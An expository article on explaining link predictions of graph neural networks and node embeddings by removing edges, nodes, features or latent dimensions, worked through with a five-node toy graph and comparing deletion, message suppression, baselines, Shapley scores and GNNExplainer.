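# Explaining predicted edges in graph models by removing features, and what such explanations say about latent dimensions

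## What does a link predictor compute, and what would explain one of its predictions?

A graph consists of nodes, which stand for objects, and edges, each of which joins two nodes. In a social network, the nodes are people and the edges are friendships. In a drug-interaction network, the nodes are drugs, and an edge joins two drugs known to interact. Many graphs also have node features, a list of numbers for each node. For a scientific paper in a citation network, the list might record which words the paper contains.

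Link prediction means estimating whether an edge exists, or will exist, between two given nodes. It is needed because recorded graphs are incomplete. *A Survey on GNN-based Link Prediction* (Sun, Song and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the observed edges from a larger set of true edges. A link predictor uses only the observed graph to classify candidate pairs as true or false edges. One old method counts common neighbours, on the assumption that two people with many friends in common probably know each other. Its predictions need no separate explanation, because the shared friends are the reason a pair ranks highly and anyone can look at them. Newer methods compute the score from learned vectors of numbers, which makes the reason for a prediction much harder to find.

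### From two nodes to one score

Hamilton, Ying and Leskovec (2017), in *Representation Learning on Graphs*, split such methods into an encoder and a decoder. The encoder assigns each node $u$ a vector $z_u$ of $d$ numbers, its node embedding, where $d$ is far smaller than the number of nodes. The decoder turns two embeddings into a score for the pair. Each of the $d$ coordinates is a latent dimension, and coordinate 7 is the same dimension for every node. Nobody decides in advance what a coordinate stands for, so any meaning it has must come from training, which sets its values.

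The most common decoder, according to *Flashlight* (2022), a paper on link decoders, is the dot product:

$$s(u,v) = z_u \cdot z_v = \sum_{k=1}^{d} z_{u,k}\, z_{v,k}$$

The score is high when the two vectors are long and point in similar directions. To get a probability, most models pass the score through the sigmoid function $\sigma(s) = 1/(1+e^{-s})$, which maps any number to between 0 and 1 and turns a score of 0 into a probability of 0.5. The sigmoid preserves order, so it doesn't change rankings. Some models instead use cosine similarity, which divides the dot product by the lengths of both vectors, so that only the angle between them matters. Scoring edges with the dot product assumes homophily, the tendency of similar nodes to link.

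Training adjusts the encoder until recorded edges score high and other pairs score low. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Reconsidering the Performance of GAE in Link Prediction*, write out the usual objective:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{N}\left(\sum_{(u,v)\in E_{pos}} \log \sigma(s(u,v)) + \sum_{(u,v)\in E_{neg}} \log\bigl(1-\sigma(s(u,v))\bigr)\right)$$

Here $E_{pos}$ holds recorded edges, $E_{neg}$ holds a sample of pairs with no recorded edge, and $N$ is the number of pairs in both together. (Some of the sampled pairs may be real edges that nobody has discovered yet. This is awkward, since those are exactly the edges a link predictor exists to find.)

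The plain encoder with a dot product is still a fair design to study, although newer designs add components that directly compare the two nodes' surroundings. When Ma and colleagues carefully tuned such a plain model, it came first or second on every benchmark they list. On ogbl-ppa, a large protein network, it ranked 78.41% of the true test edges in the top hundred against the false pairs.

### Stored vectors and computed vectors

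Encoders come in two main kinds, and the difference matters for explanation. The first, a shallow embedding, is a table that stores one vector per node. The encoder looks up the node's row, and training adjusts the table's entries directly.

DeepWalk (Perozzi, Al-Rfou and Skiena, 2014) fills the table using a method borrowed from language modelling. It starts several random walks of fixed length from every node, with each step going to a randomly chosen neighbour. It treats each walk as a sentence and each node as a word, and adjusts the vectors so that a node's vector predicts the nodes within a few steps of it on the walk. Nodes that appear near similar sets of nodes on these walks end up with similar vectors.

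Grover and Leskovec (2016), in *node2vec*, keep this scheme but bias the walks. One parameter, $p$, controls how readily a walk steps back to the node it has just left, and another, $q$, controls whether it stays close by or heads outward. The training objective models the probability of meeting node $v$ near node $u$ as

$$\Pr(v \mid u) = \frac{\exp(z_v\cdot z_u)}{\sum_{w}\exp(z_w\cdot z_u)}$$

where the sum runs over all nodes. Grover and Leskovec ran the method twice on the network of characters in *Les Misérables*, which has 77 nodes and 254 edges, with 16 dimensions each time. With $q=0.5$, clustering the vectors recovered groups of characters who share a subplot. With $q=2$ it put together characters with similar roles, such as those who bridge two subplots. So the content of the coordinates depends on how the walks ran as well as on the graph, and nothing in either table of numbers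 labels a column as "subplot" or "bridge".

Hamilton and colleagues list three drawbacks of stored tables. The number of parameters grows with the number of nodes, the encoder ignores node features, and a node that arrives after training has no vector until the model is retrained.

A graph neural network (GNN) avoids these by computing each embedding from the graph. It starts from the node features and updates them in layers, and in each layer every node combines its own vector with messages from its neighbours. *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry* (2017) gives the general form:

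$$m_v = \sum_{w\in N(v)} M(h_v, h_w, e_{vw}), \qquad h_v' = U(h_v, m_v)$$

$N(v)$ is the set of neighbours of $v$, $h_v$ is the current vector of $v$, and $e_{vw}$ holds any features of the edge itself. The functions $M$ (message) and $U$ (update) are learned. In the graph convolutional network, a common choice, one layer works out for a single node as

$$h_v' = \phi\left(W\sum_{w\in N(v)\cup\{v\}} \frac{h_w}{\sqrt{\tilde d_v\,\tilde d_w}}\right)$$

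where $\tilde d_v$ is the number of neighbours of $v$ plus one. The layer scales down the vector of each neighbour according to how many neighbours both nodes have, adds the results together with the node's own scaled vector, multiplies the sum by a trained matrix $W$, and applies a non-linear function $\phi$, for instance one that replaces negative numbers with zero. All nodes share the same $W$. After one layer a node's vector depends on its immediate neighbours, after two layers on their neighbours as well, and so on. The nodes and edges whose messages can reach the two nodes of a candidate pair make up the computation graph of that prediction. Everything outside it has no effect on the score, once training is over.

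The two kinds overlap in practice. When features are poor and the graph is large and dense, Ma and colleagues recommend giving the GNN a stored, trainable vector for every node as its input, which makes the model a shallow embedding with message passing on top.

### A five-node example

Borile, Perotti and Panisson (2023), in *Evaluating Link Prediction Explanations for Graph Neural Networks*, use a graph small enough to work by hand, with five nodes (a, b, x, y and z) and three edges (a–x, a–y and a–z). Each node has two features. A node's embedding is its own features plus the mean of its neighbours' features. This is one layer of message passing with no trained weights and no non-linear function. Node b has no neighbours, so its embedding is just its own features.

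| Node | Features | Mean of neighbours' features | Embedding | Dot product with b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | (1, 1) | 1 |
| b | (1, 0) | none | (1, 0) | – |
| x | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | (1.5, 0.5) | 1.5 |
| y | (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 1.5) | 0.5 |
| z | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | (1, 1) | 1 |

The prediction to explain is the edge a–b. Its dot product is $1\cdot 1 + 1\cdot 0 = 1$, which the sigmoid turns into a probability of about 0.73. (Borile and colleagues use cosine similarity for this example, which comes to about 0.71. The dot product makes the arithmetic easier to follow.)

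Ma and colleagues show that for a linear encoder, the dot product is a weighted sum over pairs of nodes, one from each neighbourhood, where each pair contributes the dot product of its features. If all nodes have features at right angles to one another, only shared nodes contribute, and the score becomes a weighted count of common neighbours, much like the older method. In the toy graph, b's neighbourhood contains only b, so the sum has one term for each node in a's neighbourhood. Node a itself contributes 0.5, x contributes 1/3, y contributes 0 and z contributes 1/6, which add up to 1.

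Those numbers are only one defensible measure of how much each of the three edges matters, even with five nodes and no training. Borile and colleagues instead count a–x as positive, a–y as negative because it pushes a's embedding away from b's, and a–z as neutral. The two measures differ on a–y and a–z because the embedding contains a mean, so removing one neighbour changes the weight of the others.

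Nodes a and z have the same embedding, so the model gives a–b and z–b the same score. But the table also shows that the score of a–b depends on three edges, while the score of z–b depends only on the edge a–z. An explanation in terms of edges therefore has to distinguish two predictions that can't be told apart from the embeddings alone.

### Who wants a reason

Drug interactions are the clearest example. Nobody can test every pair of drugs in a laboratory, so pharmacologists use predictions to decide which pairs to examine first. Reza, Kader and colleagues (2026) reviewed 60 studies of graph models for this purpose in *Graph-Based Machine Learning for Predicting Drug–Drug Interactions*. They judged the models promising for choosing what to investigate but insufficient on their own for clinical decisions, and they found few explanations that anyone had independently validated. They also warn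 against treating the parts of the input that a model weights heavily as proof of a biological mechanism. Explaining a model's score does not establish whether the two drugs interact.

Link predictions are hard to explain partly because graphs can be dense. The interaction network that Borile and colleagues tested has 1,514 drugs and 48,514 edges, or about 64 interactions per drug, so even a one-layer model combines far more neighbours than a pharmacologist wants to read through. An explanation that safely leaves out most of them would save the pharmacologist work.

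In *A foundation model for clinician-centered drug repurposing*, Huang, Chandak and colleagues (2024) make a similar case for predicted links between drugs and diseases. Experts want to check the hypothesis behind a prediction, which they can't do from a likelihood score alone, so the system also supplies paths through a medical knowledge graph that connect the drug to the disease. Twelve clinicians, researchers and pharmacists assessed 16 of its predictions. Huang and colleagues call the results encouraging, though with only twelve participants the study was a pilot.

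In recommendation, the stakes are usually lower and the question is more familiar: why was this item recommended to this person? *PaGE-Link* (2023) explains a predicted link by paths between its two nodes. In its evaluation, which covered 100 predicted links between authors and papers, people chose the best explanation of why the model predicted that the author would like the paper. Of 340 answers, 78.79% favoured the paths over the output of two other explainers. This is good evidence about which explanations people find helpful, but weaker evidence about what the model computed, because the respondents could not see that.

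### Inputs, training edges and latent dimensions

These users can all ask "why this edge?" but want different things. An attribution is a set of numbers for how much each part contributed to one output, so computing one requires first deciding what the parts are.

The parts can be the inputs used in scoring, which are the edges, nodes and features in the computation graph. In the toy graph, we would ask how the edges a–x, a–y and a–z, or the two features of x, affect the score. Most GNN explainers work on these inputs.

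The edges that explain a prediction can be the ones the model was trained on. The toy model has no trained weights, so asking which training edges affected a prediction doesn't apply to it. For DeepWalk, that is nearly the only question about edges worth asking. Once its table of node vectors exists, scoring a pair uses only two stored rows, so deleting an edge from the graph changes no scores. The edge affected the scores earlier, by shaping the vectors during training. In a GNN, the same edge can be a training example and later carry messages during scoring. An explainer that deletes it from the input measures only the effect of carrying messages.

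An explanation can also use the latent dimensions. A dot-product score is a sum with one term per dimension, so each dimension's contribution is easy to calculate. For a–b, the first dimension contributes 1 and the second contributes 0, so the first accounts for the whole score.

In the toy model, the first dimension is the first input feature summed over a node and its neighbours, so if that feature has a name, the dimension does too. But a trained GNN multiplies by $W$ at every layer, which mixes the features together, and DeepWalk has no input features to trace back to. Perozzi and colleagues describe DeepWalk's dimensions as distributed, meaning that several dimensions together express each social phenomenon and each dimension helps express several phenomena. A pharmacologist may therefore learn nothing from being told that dimension 7 contributed most, even if it is true.

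### Local and global explanations

A local explanation concerns one prediction, while a global explanation concerns a model, or one component of it, across all inputs. In the toy graph, the first dimension supplies all of the score for a–b, three quarters of the score for a–x, half for a–z and a quarter for a–y. Each of these statements is correct for its own edge, but none describes the first dimension across all inputs.

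In *DINE*, a paper about making the dimensions of node embeddings easier to interpret, Piaggesi, Khosla and colleagues (2023) state this gap as a general claim. They consider methods that explain a decision by picking out input features, or nodes and edges in the computation graph, and conclude that a latent dimension's meaning "can still not be explained using these local methods". Their first reason is that if the features are embedding coordinates, picking out the important ones gives the user a list that nobody can interpret. Their second is that an explanation made of nodes and edges, though a useful first step, applies to one decision and does not generalize to the whole model.

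Piaggesi, Panisson and Khosla (2024) point out in *Disentangled and Self-Explainable Node Representation Learning* that a dimension may correspond to a whole cluster of nodes, which the computation graph of a single prediction usually does not fully contain.

The claim could mean that no single local explanation gives the meaning of a dimension, and the four fractions above are enough to make that plausible. It could also mean, more strongly, that local scores have no part in finding such a meaning. The stronger meaning cannot be the intended one, because the DINE paper's own account of a dimension starts from removal scores for individual edges and collects them over the entire graph. The dispute is over what collecting the scores adds, and whether the resulting set of edges counts as a meaning.

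## What does it mean to remove a part of a graph or a model?

A removal-based explainer removes a part of the graph or model, runs the model again and records how the output changes. Most models can't run on an input with a part missing, which leaves much to decide about how to remove it. In the five-node toy graph, node z can appear helpful, irrelevant or slightly harmful to the predicted edge a–b, depending only on how the explainer removes z.

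### The choices behind a removal score

Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, compared 26 explanation methods and found that three choices define each one: how the method removes features, which model behaviour it examines, and how it summarises each feature's influence. The choices are independent, so every combination gives a possible method. The framework covers any function that can handle missing inputs. For a link predictor, the parts removed can be edges, nodes, node features or latent dimensions.

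Once we choose how to remove parts and which behaviour to examine, we can define a function $u(S)$ as the model's behaviour when only the parts in the set $S$ are present. If $D$ is the set of all $n$ parts, $u(D)$ is the original output and $u(\varnothing)$ is the output with every part removed.

The behaviour is usually the prediction itself, such as the dot product of a candidate edge or its probability. A method can also examine the loss, which measures how wrong the prediction is, either on one example or averaged over a dataset, which makes the explanation global. When the summary is the Shapley value (defined below), the global scores are the averages of the local ones, as Covert and colleagues point out. A global score of this kind measures only how much the model's accuracy depends on a part.

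### Leave-one-out, keep-only and Shapley scores

The leave-one-out score removes one part and keeps all the others:

$$a_i = u(D) - u(D\setminus\{i\})$$

The keep-only score starts with nothing and adds a single part:

$$a_i = u(\{i\}) - u(\varnothing)$$

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a group's earnings among its members. Put the parts in some order, add them one at a time, and note how much the output changes when part $i$ arrives. The Shapley value is the average of that change over all possible orders:

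$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{S\subseteq D\setminus\{i\}} \binom{n-1}{|S|}^{-1}\bigl(u(S\cup\{i\})-u(S)\bigr)$$

The factor in front of each difference is the share of orders in which exactly the members of $S$ are added before $i$. Shapley values always add up to $u(D)-u(\varnothing)$, the total effect of all the parts, while leave-one-out and keep-only scores generally don't.

Suppose two separate paths connect two people, and a model predicts an edge between them if at least one path is present. Its output is 1 when it predicts the edge and 0 otherwise. Removing either path leaves the output at 1 because the other path remains, so each path gets a leave-one-out score of 0. Adding either path to an empty graph raises the output from 0 to 1, so each gets a keep-only score of 1. The Shapley value averages a path's effect over the two orders in which the paths can be added. A path changes the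 output by 1 when it is added first and by 0 when it is added second, so its Shapley value is one half.

Removing both paths destroys the prediction, even though the leave-one-out scores make each path look unimportant. Covert and colleagues warn that removing features one at a time can make any group of correlated features look unimportant. Such redundancy is common enough in graphs that *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) lists it among the pitfalls of testing explainers, since several different reasons can each produce the right label.

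The Shapley value also loses information. If the model needs both paths, each path has a leave-one-out score of 1 and a keep-only score of 0, but its Shapley value is one half, the same as when either path will do. So the Shapley value alone can't distinguish the two cases, while the two simpler scores can. Another option is to score pairs and larger groups as well. *Exact Computation of Any-Order Shapley Interactions for Graph Neural Networks* (2025) does this for groups of nodes. In the two-path example, the pair's score is the output with both paths, minus the outputs with each path alone, plus the output with neither. This score is −1 when either path will do and +1 when the model needs both.

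The scores also depend on what counts as a part. Suppose each of the two redundant paths consists of two edges, and the explainer scores edges instead of paths. Every edge then has a leave-one-out score of 0 and a keep-only score of 0, because a single edge does not complete a path. The Shapley value of each edge is one quarter.

Computing leave-one-out scores takes one extra run of the model per part, while computing exact Shapley values takes a run for every subset of the parts, unless the model's structure allows a shortcut. For a drug with 64 recorded interactions, that is $2^{64}$ subsets, or about 18 quintillion. *GNNShap* (2024), which divides a prediction among the edges of its computation graph, therefore samples some of the subsets and estimates the values by weighted regression.

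### Deleting an edge or silencing it

Removing an edge from a GNN can mean different things. An edge carries a message, but it also adds to a node's neighbour count, which many models use to scale every other message. In structural deletion, an explainer deletes the edge from the graph and lets the model recompute everything that depends on it, including neighbour counts and attention weights (learned weights that divide a node's attention among its neighbours). In message suppression, the explainer sets the edge's message to zero and leaves the rest of the computation unchanged.

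The toy graph is small enough to do both by hand. The dot product for a–b is the first coordinate of a's embedding. Since x, y and z supply 1, 0 and 0.5 to that coordinate, the original score is $0.5 + 1.5/3 = 1$.

Deleting the edge a–y leaves a with two neighbours, so the score rises to $0.5 + 1.5/2 = 1.25$. Suppressing the message from y leaves the score at 1, because that message was already 0 and the sum is still divided by three.

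| Edge removed | Score after deletion | Score after suppression |
|---|---|---|
| a–x | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| a–y | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| a–z | 1.00 | 0.83 |

Edge a–y counts against the link under deletion but is neutral under suppression, while a–z is neutral under deletion but accounts for a sixth of the score under suppression. The deletion scores have the same signs that Borile and colleagues assign to the three edges, and the suppression scores match the weighted sum over pairs of nodes.

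Let node a have $k$ neighbours, and let $f_i$ be what neighbour $i$ supplies. The leave-one-out score is $f_i/k$ under suppression, which compares the neighbour with zero, and $(f_i - \bar f)/k$ under deletion, which compares it with $\bar f$, the average over the other neighbours. Node z supplies 0.5, which is the average of x and y, so deleting it has no effect. The two scores still disagree in large neighbourhoods, because both shrink in proportion to $1/k$.

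The way of removing an edge also interacts with the summary:

| Edge | Deletion, leave-one-out | Deletion, keep-only | Deletion, Shapley | Suppression, any of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a–x | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| a–y | −0.25 | 0.00 | −0.21 | 0.00 |
| a–z | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Total | 0.00 | 1.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

With all three edges removed, the score is 0.5 under both suppression and deletion, so the edges together contribute 0.5. Under suppression, each message adds a fixed amount regardless of which others are present, so all the summaries agree. Under deletion, removing one edge changes the weight of the others. The leave-one-out scores then sum to zero, and a–z is neutral only by the leave-one-out summary.

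Which operation is right depends on the question. A pharmacologist who wants to know what the model would have predicted if nobody had recorded a certain interaction needs deletion, while one who wants to know whether the model used what it received from a certain neighbour needs suppression. Explainers rarely offer users this choice, and sometimes the operation depends on the software implementation. *GNNExplainer* (Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2019), the first general explainer for GNNs, describes its method as a mask on the adjacency matrix, the table that records which nodes share an edge. Read literally, this changes the graph, but the implementation in PyTorch Geometric, a widely used library, multiplies the messages by the mask after normalization instead.

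### When the two operations agree

Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?*, proved that deletion and suppression coincide if every layer of the model meets two conditions:

- Adding messages made of zeros never changes the combined message. This is true of a sum but not of a mean, since the zeros still count in the denominator.
- The weights on the surviving messages don't depend on which other edges exist. Fixed weights satisfy this. Scaling by neighbour counts violates it, and so does attention, because the attention weights over a neighbourhood have to add up to one.

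The proof goes layer by layer. Both operations start from the same node features, so the messages in the first layer are the same. Under the two conditions, each node also gets the same combined message, so the vectors that enter the next layer are the same, and the argument repeats for each later layer. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. A mean that first multiplies each message by the number of neighbours violates both conditions, but the two operations still give the same result because this mean equals a sum.

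The theorem also requires the output to depend only on the final node vectors. A dot-product link score meets this requirement, so the theorem applies to link prediction without modification. It would not cover a decoder that also counts common neighbours, because that count can change when an edge is deleted but not when only its message is suppressed.

When the layer takes a sum, Di Mauro and colleagues give the first-layer difference between the two operations at node $v$ exactly:

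$$\Delta_v = \sum_{\text{surviving edges } (u,v)} \bigl(c_{uv}^{\text{after}} - c_{uv}^{\text{before}}\bigr)\,\psi(u,v)$$

Here $\psi(u,v)$ is the message from $u$ to $v$, and $c_{uv}$ is its weight before and after the deletion. The removed edge doesn't appear in the formula, so the whole difference comes from the edges that stay. The toy graph's mean fits the formula if we write it as a sum where each weight is one over the number of neighbours. Deleting a–y raises the weights on x and z from 1/3 to 1/2, which adds $\tfrac16\cdot 1 + \tfrac16\cdot 0.5 = 0.25$ to the first coordinate, the gap between 1.25 and 1.00.

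### Does it matter in trained models?

Di Mauro and colleagues tested this on nine graph-classification datasets with three kinds of GNN. Graph isomorphism networks (GINs) add up messages with fixed weights and so satisfy both conditions. Graph convolutional networks (GCNs) scale messages by neighbour counts, and GATv2 models use attention. For each dataset and kind of GNN, they trained 40 models, with ten random seeds at each of four depths, and explained each model's predictions on up to 50 test graphs.

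They ranked the edges of each graph twice with integrated gradients, a method that multiplies every edge by a scaling factor, raises all the factors from 0 to 1 together and adds up how strongly the output responds to each. For one ranking, they applied the factor before the normalization or attention step, so that changing it also changed the weights of other edges, as in deletion. For the other, they applied it to the finished message, as in suppression. They then removed the top-ranked edges in steps, up to half the graph, and measured the area under the curve of the change in output, testing each ranking with both deletion and suppression. This is a version of a fidelity test, which scores an explanation by how the output changes when the parts it identifies as important are removed.

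If the operation didn't matter, one ranking's advantage over the other would be the same under both tests. It should not matter for the nine GIN cells, and their outputs under the two operations never differed by more than about 0.00001, which is rounding error. Of the 11 GCN and GATv2 cells with usable classifiers, 10 showed an interaction, in which the deletion-based ranking did better relative to the suppression-based one when the test also used deletion. The direction was the same for all ten seeds in each of those cells. In nine of them, each ranking beat the other on the test that used the same operation it was built with. In the tenth, which used a synthetic dataset, the suppression-based ranking did better on both tests, though by much less when the test used deletion.

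So an explainer can score well partly because its evaluator removes edges the same way the explainer does. This is a serious problem for published comparisons that don't state which removal operation they used.

The exact count depends on which output is measured and whether the two directions of an edge are removed together. With the predicted probability as the output, there were still ten interactions, but not in the same ten cells. With the margin between the predicted class and the rest, there were nine. The choice of output matters even in the toy graph, where deleting a–x and deleting a–y change the dot product by the same amount in opposite directions, but the probability falls by 0.052 in one case and rises by 0.046 in the other, because the sigmoid flattens out at high scores. A GNN treats an undirected edge as two directed ones, and the main analysis ranked and removed them separately,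 which can leave one direction in the graph. When Di Mauro and colleagues removed both directions together, all 11 cells showed the interaction.

The evidence from GNNExplainer, which learns a mask over the edges by optimization, is weaker. When Di Mauro and colleagues used its rankings unchanged, the two tests gave measurably different areas in seven of the 11 cells, though not always in the same direction. When they built one version of the mask for each operation, each version did better on its own test in only four cells. Restarting GNNExplainer on the same graph often produced a quite different ranking, and a separate pilot with up to 1,600 optimization steps didn't fix the problem. This instability makes it hard to tell how the choice of operation affects the results.

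All of this comes from graph classification, and the three usable GATv2 cells are all molecular datasets. The theorem carries over to link prediction, but the effect sizes may not. Di Mauro and colleagues don't claim that either operation is the correct one, or that a larger area means a better explanation.

### What goes in place of a feature

A model expects a number for every node feature, so an explainer that removes a feature has to substitute another value, called a baseline. Edges seem not to need one, because a graph classifier can always be run on a graph with some edges missing, as *GRAPHSHAP* (2022) points out. Yet *On Explainability of Graph Neural Networks via Subgraph Explorations* (2021) keeps the edges and sets the features of removed nodes to zero, on the grounds that graphs are very sensitive to changes in structure. *GraphSVX* (Duval and Malliaros, 2021) instead disconnects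 removed nodes from the graph, which it says totally removes their effect. When it removes features of the node being explained, it replaces them with the dataset average. PGM-Explainer, as described in the same paper, keeps the edges and gives a removed node average features.

In the toy graph the average node has features (0.6, 0.4). Removing each of a's neighbours in these three ways gives the following scores for a–b:

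| Node removed | Cut off from the graph | Features set to zero | Features set to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| y | 1.25 | 1.00 | 1.20 |
| z | 1.00 | 0.83 | 1.03 |

The original score is 1, so z is irrelevant by one method, helpful by another and slightly harmful by the third. None of these results is wrong. Node z helps compared with no message at all, but it does slight harm compared with an average node because it supplies a little less of the feature that b has.

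Setting a feature to 0 changes nothing if it is already 0, as node y's first feature is. *A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs* (2020) points out that if a feature records whether something is present, a zero baseline always gives no credit to its absence, even when the model relies on that absence. In a citation network whose features record words, an explanation using this baseline could never attribute a paper's predicted link to a word the paper lacks. Ying and colleagues noticed that masking with zeros also misses features that matter but have values close to zero, so they draw replacement values from those the feature takes on other nodes.

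If the model is linear, as the toy model is, replacing a feature with randomly drawn values gives the same result on average as replacing it with its average value. Otherwise the results can differ. For example, if a feature is +1 and −1 equally often and a layer turns negative numbers into zero, the layer outputs 0 for the feature's average value of 0, but its average output over the drawn values is 0.5.

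Covert and colleagues argue for a stricter version of sampling, in which the replacement also depends on the parts that remain:

$$u(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\mid X_S = x_S\bigr]$$

One way to remove features is to average the model's output $f$ over the values they tend to take given the observed values of the remaining features. This is provably the only way to extend the model to partial inputs that is consistent with both the laws of probability and the actual distribution of the data. Sampling each removed feature without regard to the rest approximates this by treating the features as independent, and replacing each one with its average also assumes that the model is linear. However, the conditional distribution is hard to estimate. For edges, it requires the probability that a removed edge exists given the rest of the graph, which is what a link predictor is supposed to estimate.

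Two recent papers report that the choice of baseline makes little difference, but their tests don't quite show this. *TN-SHAP-G* (2026) estimates Shapley values for the nodes of small molecules and compares them with exact values. The two match closely, with a cosine similarity of 0.976 when absent nodes are filled with zeros and 0.997 when they are filled with averages. But each comparison uses exact values computed with the same baseline, so it tests the estimator and leaves open whether the two baselines agree. In the same experiment, filling absent nodes with ones made the model's output vary about thirty times as much as with the other baselines, so the baseline can change how much variation there is to explain. *OperatorSHAP* (2026), which explains models of physical systems, also tests each baseline against its own reference. It recommends choosing the baseline case by case, since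 no single value always works. For example, zero heat is a neutral state, but zero permeability blocks the flow of a fluid.

### Inputs the model never met in training

Removal can also produce inputs unlike anything in the training data, which makes it unclear whether the output changed because the part mattered or because the input was strange. For example, deleting a bond can leave a chemically invalid molecule. Schlichtkrull, De Cao and Titov (2020), in *Interpreting Graph Neural Networks for NLP With Differentiable Edge Masking*, observed that a GNN trained on graphs where every node has many neighbours may become unstable when some nodes have few. They added that many edges may be superfluous except for normalization. In the toy graph, the message along edge a–y contributes nothing to the score of a–b, and the edge matters only because the model counts it. Their method therefore keeps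 every edge and replaces unneeded messages with a learned vector for each layer.

Message suppression keeps the neighbour counts intact, but a message of exactly zero may also never have occurred in training. Many explainers also use partial masks that multiply a message by, say, 0.4. The resulting fractional edge can carry a meaning that the original graph didn't have, a risk that Duval and Malliaros describe as "introduced evidence". One can instead retrain the model without the part, but what the model would have learned is a different question.

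*NICE* (Luo, Yin and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the problem to the size of the messages. Multiplying a message by a mask value $\rho$ between 0 and 1 shrinks it, and the paper proves a lower bound on the resulting drop in the average squared length of a layer's messages. If one edge accounts for a fifth of the total squared length and has a mask value of 0.5, the total falls by at least $(1-0.25)\times 0.2$, or 15%. In the paper's experiments, the shortfall persisted or widened from layer to layer. It appeared even when the mask was the benchmark's annotated explanation, so bad explanations can't be the only cause.

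This is a separate problem from the one with neighbour counts, since it also appears in GINs, where deletion and suppression are the same. Their alternative is to replace the content of a message and keep its length. For a message $m$, they draw a vector $\epsilon$ of the same length in a random direction and send

$$\tilde m = \sqrt{\rho}\,m + \sqrt{1-\rho}\,\epsilon$$

At $\rho=1$ this is the original message, and at $\rho=0$ it is pure noise. The expected squared length is the same for every $\rho$, because the random direction is as likely to point with $m$ as against it. NICE then searches for the least restoration needed to recover the prediction reliably, and scores each edge by its contribution during the restoration.

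In the toy graph, replacing x's message with noise gives an average score of 0.67 for a–b, the same as suppressing it, but single draws range from 0.33 to 1.00. In a linear model, then, noise has the same average effect as setting the message to zero, but it adds variance. Any advantage of using noise must come from the non-linear parts of a real GNN.

Luo and colleagues tested NICE on eight graph-classification benchmarks with GIN classifiers. They report that its recall, the share of annotated edges included in an explainer's top 30%, was on average 8.67% higher than the strongest rival's. But on a benchmark about benzene rings, D4Explainer recovered 96.83% of the annotated edges, while NICE recovered 82.60%.

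Luo and colleagues' direct comparison of noise with masking is harder to interpret. On a benchmark called Rings-Max, they applied both operations using the annotated explanation and then a random one of the same size. Masking reduced the prediction by 0.36 with the annotated edges and 0.48 with random ones, while noise reduced it by only 0.14 and 0.13. They take the smaller drops as a sign that noise keeps the model closer to normal operation, and it probably does. But a useful removal should reduce the prediction more when the explanation is wrong, and noise reduced it by about the same amount in both cases. The recall figures are better evidence for the method, although they come from the whole NICE procedure and don't isolate the effect of the noise.

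## How do perturbation explainers find the part of the graph that mattered?

Perturbation explainers change the input repeatedly and record the model's output. Scoring one set of edges by removing it takes a single run of the model, but there are too many sets to try them all. On Cora, a citation network often used for testing, a two-layer GNN's classification of a paper depends on about 159 edges on average, according to *GNNShap*. Those edges have about $7\times10^{47}$ subsets. Each explainer has its own way of avoiding most of these runs. Their inventors mostly tested them on classifying nodes or whole graphs, but the same procedures can be applied to the score of a candidate edge.

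### Learning a mask for one prediction

GNNExplainer replaces the yes-or-no choice for each edge with a number that gradient descent can adjust. Ying and colleagues start from mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. They look for the small subgraph $G_S$, with node features $X_S$, that has the most mutual information with the prediction $Y$:

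$$\max_{G_S}\; MI\bigl(Y,(G_S,X_S)\bigr) = H(Y) - H(Y\mid G=G_S,\,X=X_S)$$

$H$ is entropy, the amount of uncertainty in a distribution. The trained model doesn't change, so $H(Y)$ is constant, and the task is to find the small subgraph that gives the model's prediction the least uncertainty.

Searching all subgraphs is impossible, so Ying and colleagues treat the subgraph as random, with each edge present or absent independently of the others. They then run the model once on a graph with fractional edges, instead of averaging its output over many random subgraphs. The mathematical argument for this shortcut assumes that the model is convex, which GNNs generally aren't, and Ying and colleagues rely on their experiments to show that it often works anyway. With $m_e$ as the mask value of edge $e$, between 0 and 1, the method minimises

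$$-\log P(y\mid A\odot m,\,X) \;+\; \lambda\sum_e m_e \;+\; \mu\sum_e H(m_e)$$

Here $y$ is the predicted class, and $A\odot m$ is the adjacency matrix with each edge multiplied by its mask value. The size penalty, with weight $\lambda$, favours small explanations. The entropy penalty, with weight $\mu$, pushes every mask value towards 0 or 1. A second mask selects node features in the same way. Finally, the method drops edges with low mask values and returns the rest.

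The contents of the explanation depend largely on the size penalty. Suppose the mask suppresses messages in the five-node toy graph and there is no entropy penalty. The score of a–b is then $0.5 + m_{ax}/3 + m_{az}/6$, because the message from y adds nothing. With $\lambda=0.03$, the best mask keeps a–x and a–z in full. With $\lambda=0.07$ it keeps only a–x, and with $\lambda=0.15$ it keeps no edges. The trained model provides no basis for choosing among these values.

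The objective also favours subgraphs that make the model more confident than it was originally. If we delete edges from the toy graph instead of suppressing messages, keeping only a–x raises the score from 1 to 1.5. These explanations tend to leave out evidence against the prediction, such as a–y, even though that evidence affected the original score.

Ying and colleagues tested GNNExplainer on synthetic graphs made by attaching 80 copies of a small pattern, or motif, to a larger base graph. In one graph the motif is a five-node "house", and the model has to predict whether a node is at the top, middle or bottom of a house or outside all of them. They counted the motif's edges as the correct explanation. GNNExplainer was on average 17.1% more accurate than gradients and attention weights, and up to 43.0% more accurate on the hardest dataset, which attaches three-by-three grids to a binary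 tree. However, they set the size of each explanation to the size of the motif, which a real user wouldn't know. The test also assumes the model relies on the entire motif.

Each new prediction needs its own optimization. In *GNNShap*'s tests, explaining 100 Cora papers with 200 steps each took 96 seconds, which is practical for a few predictions but not for millions. Di Mauro and colleagues found that the result can also change between runs.

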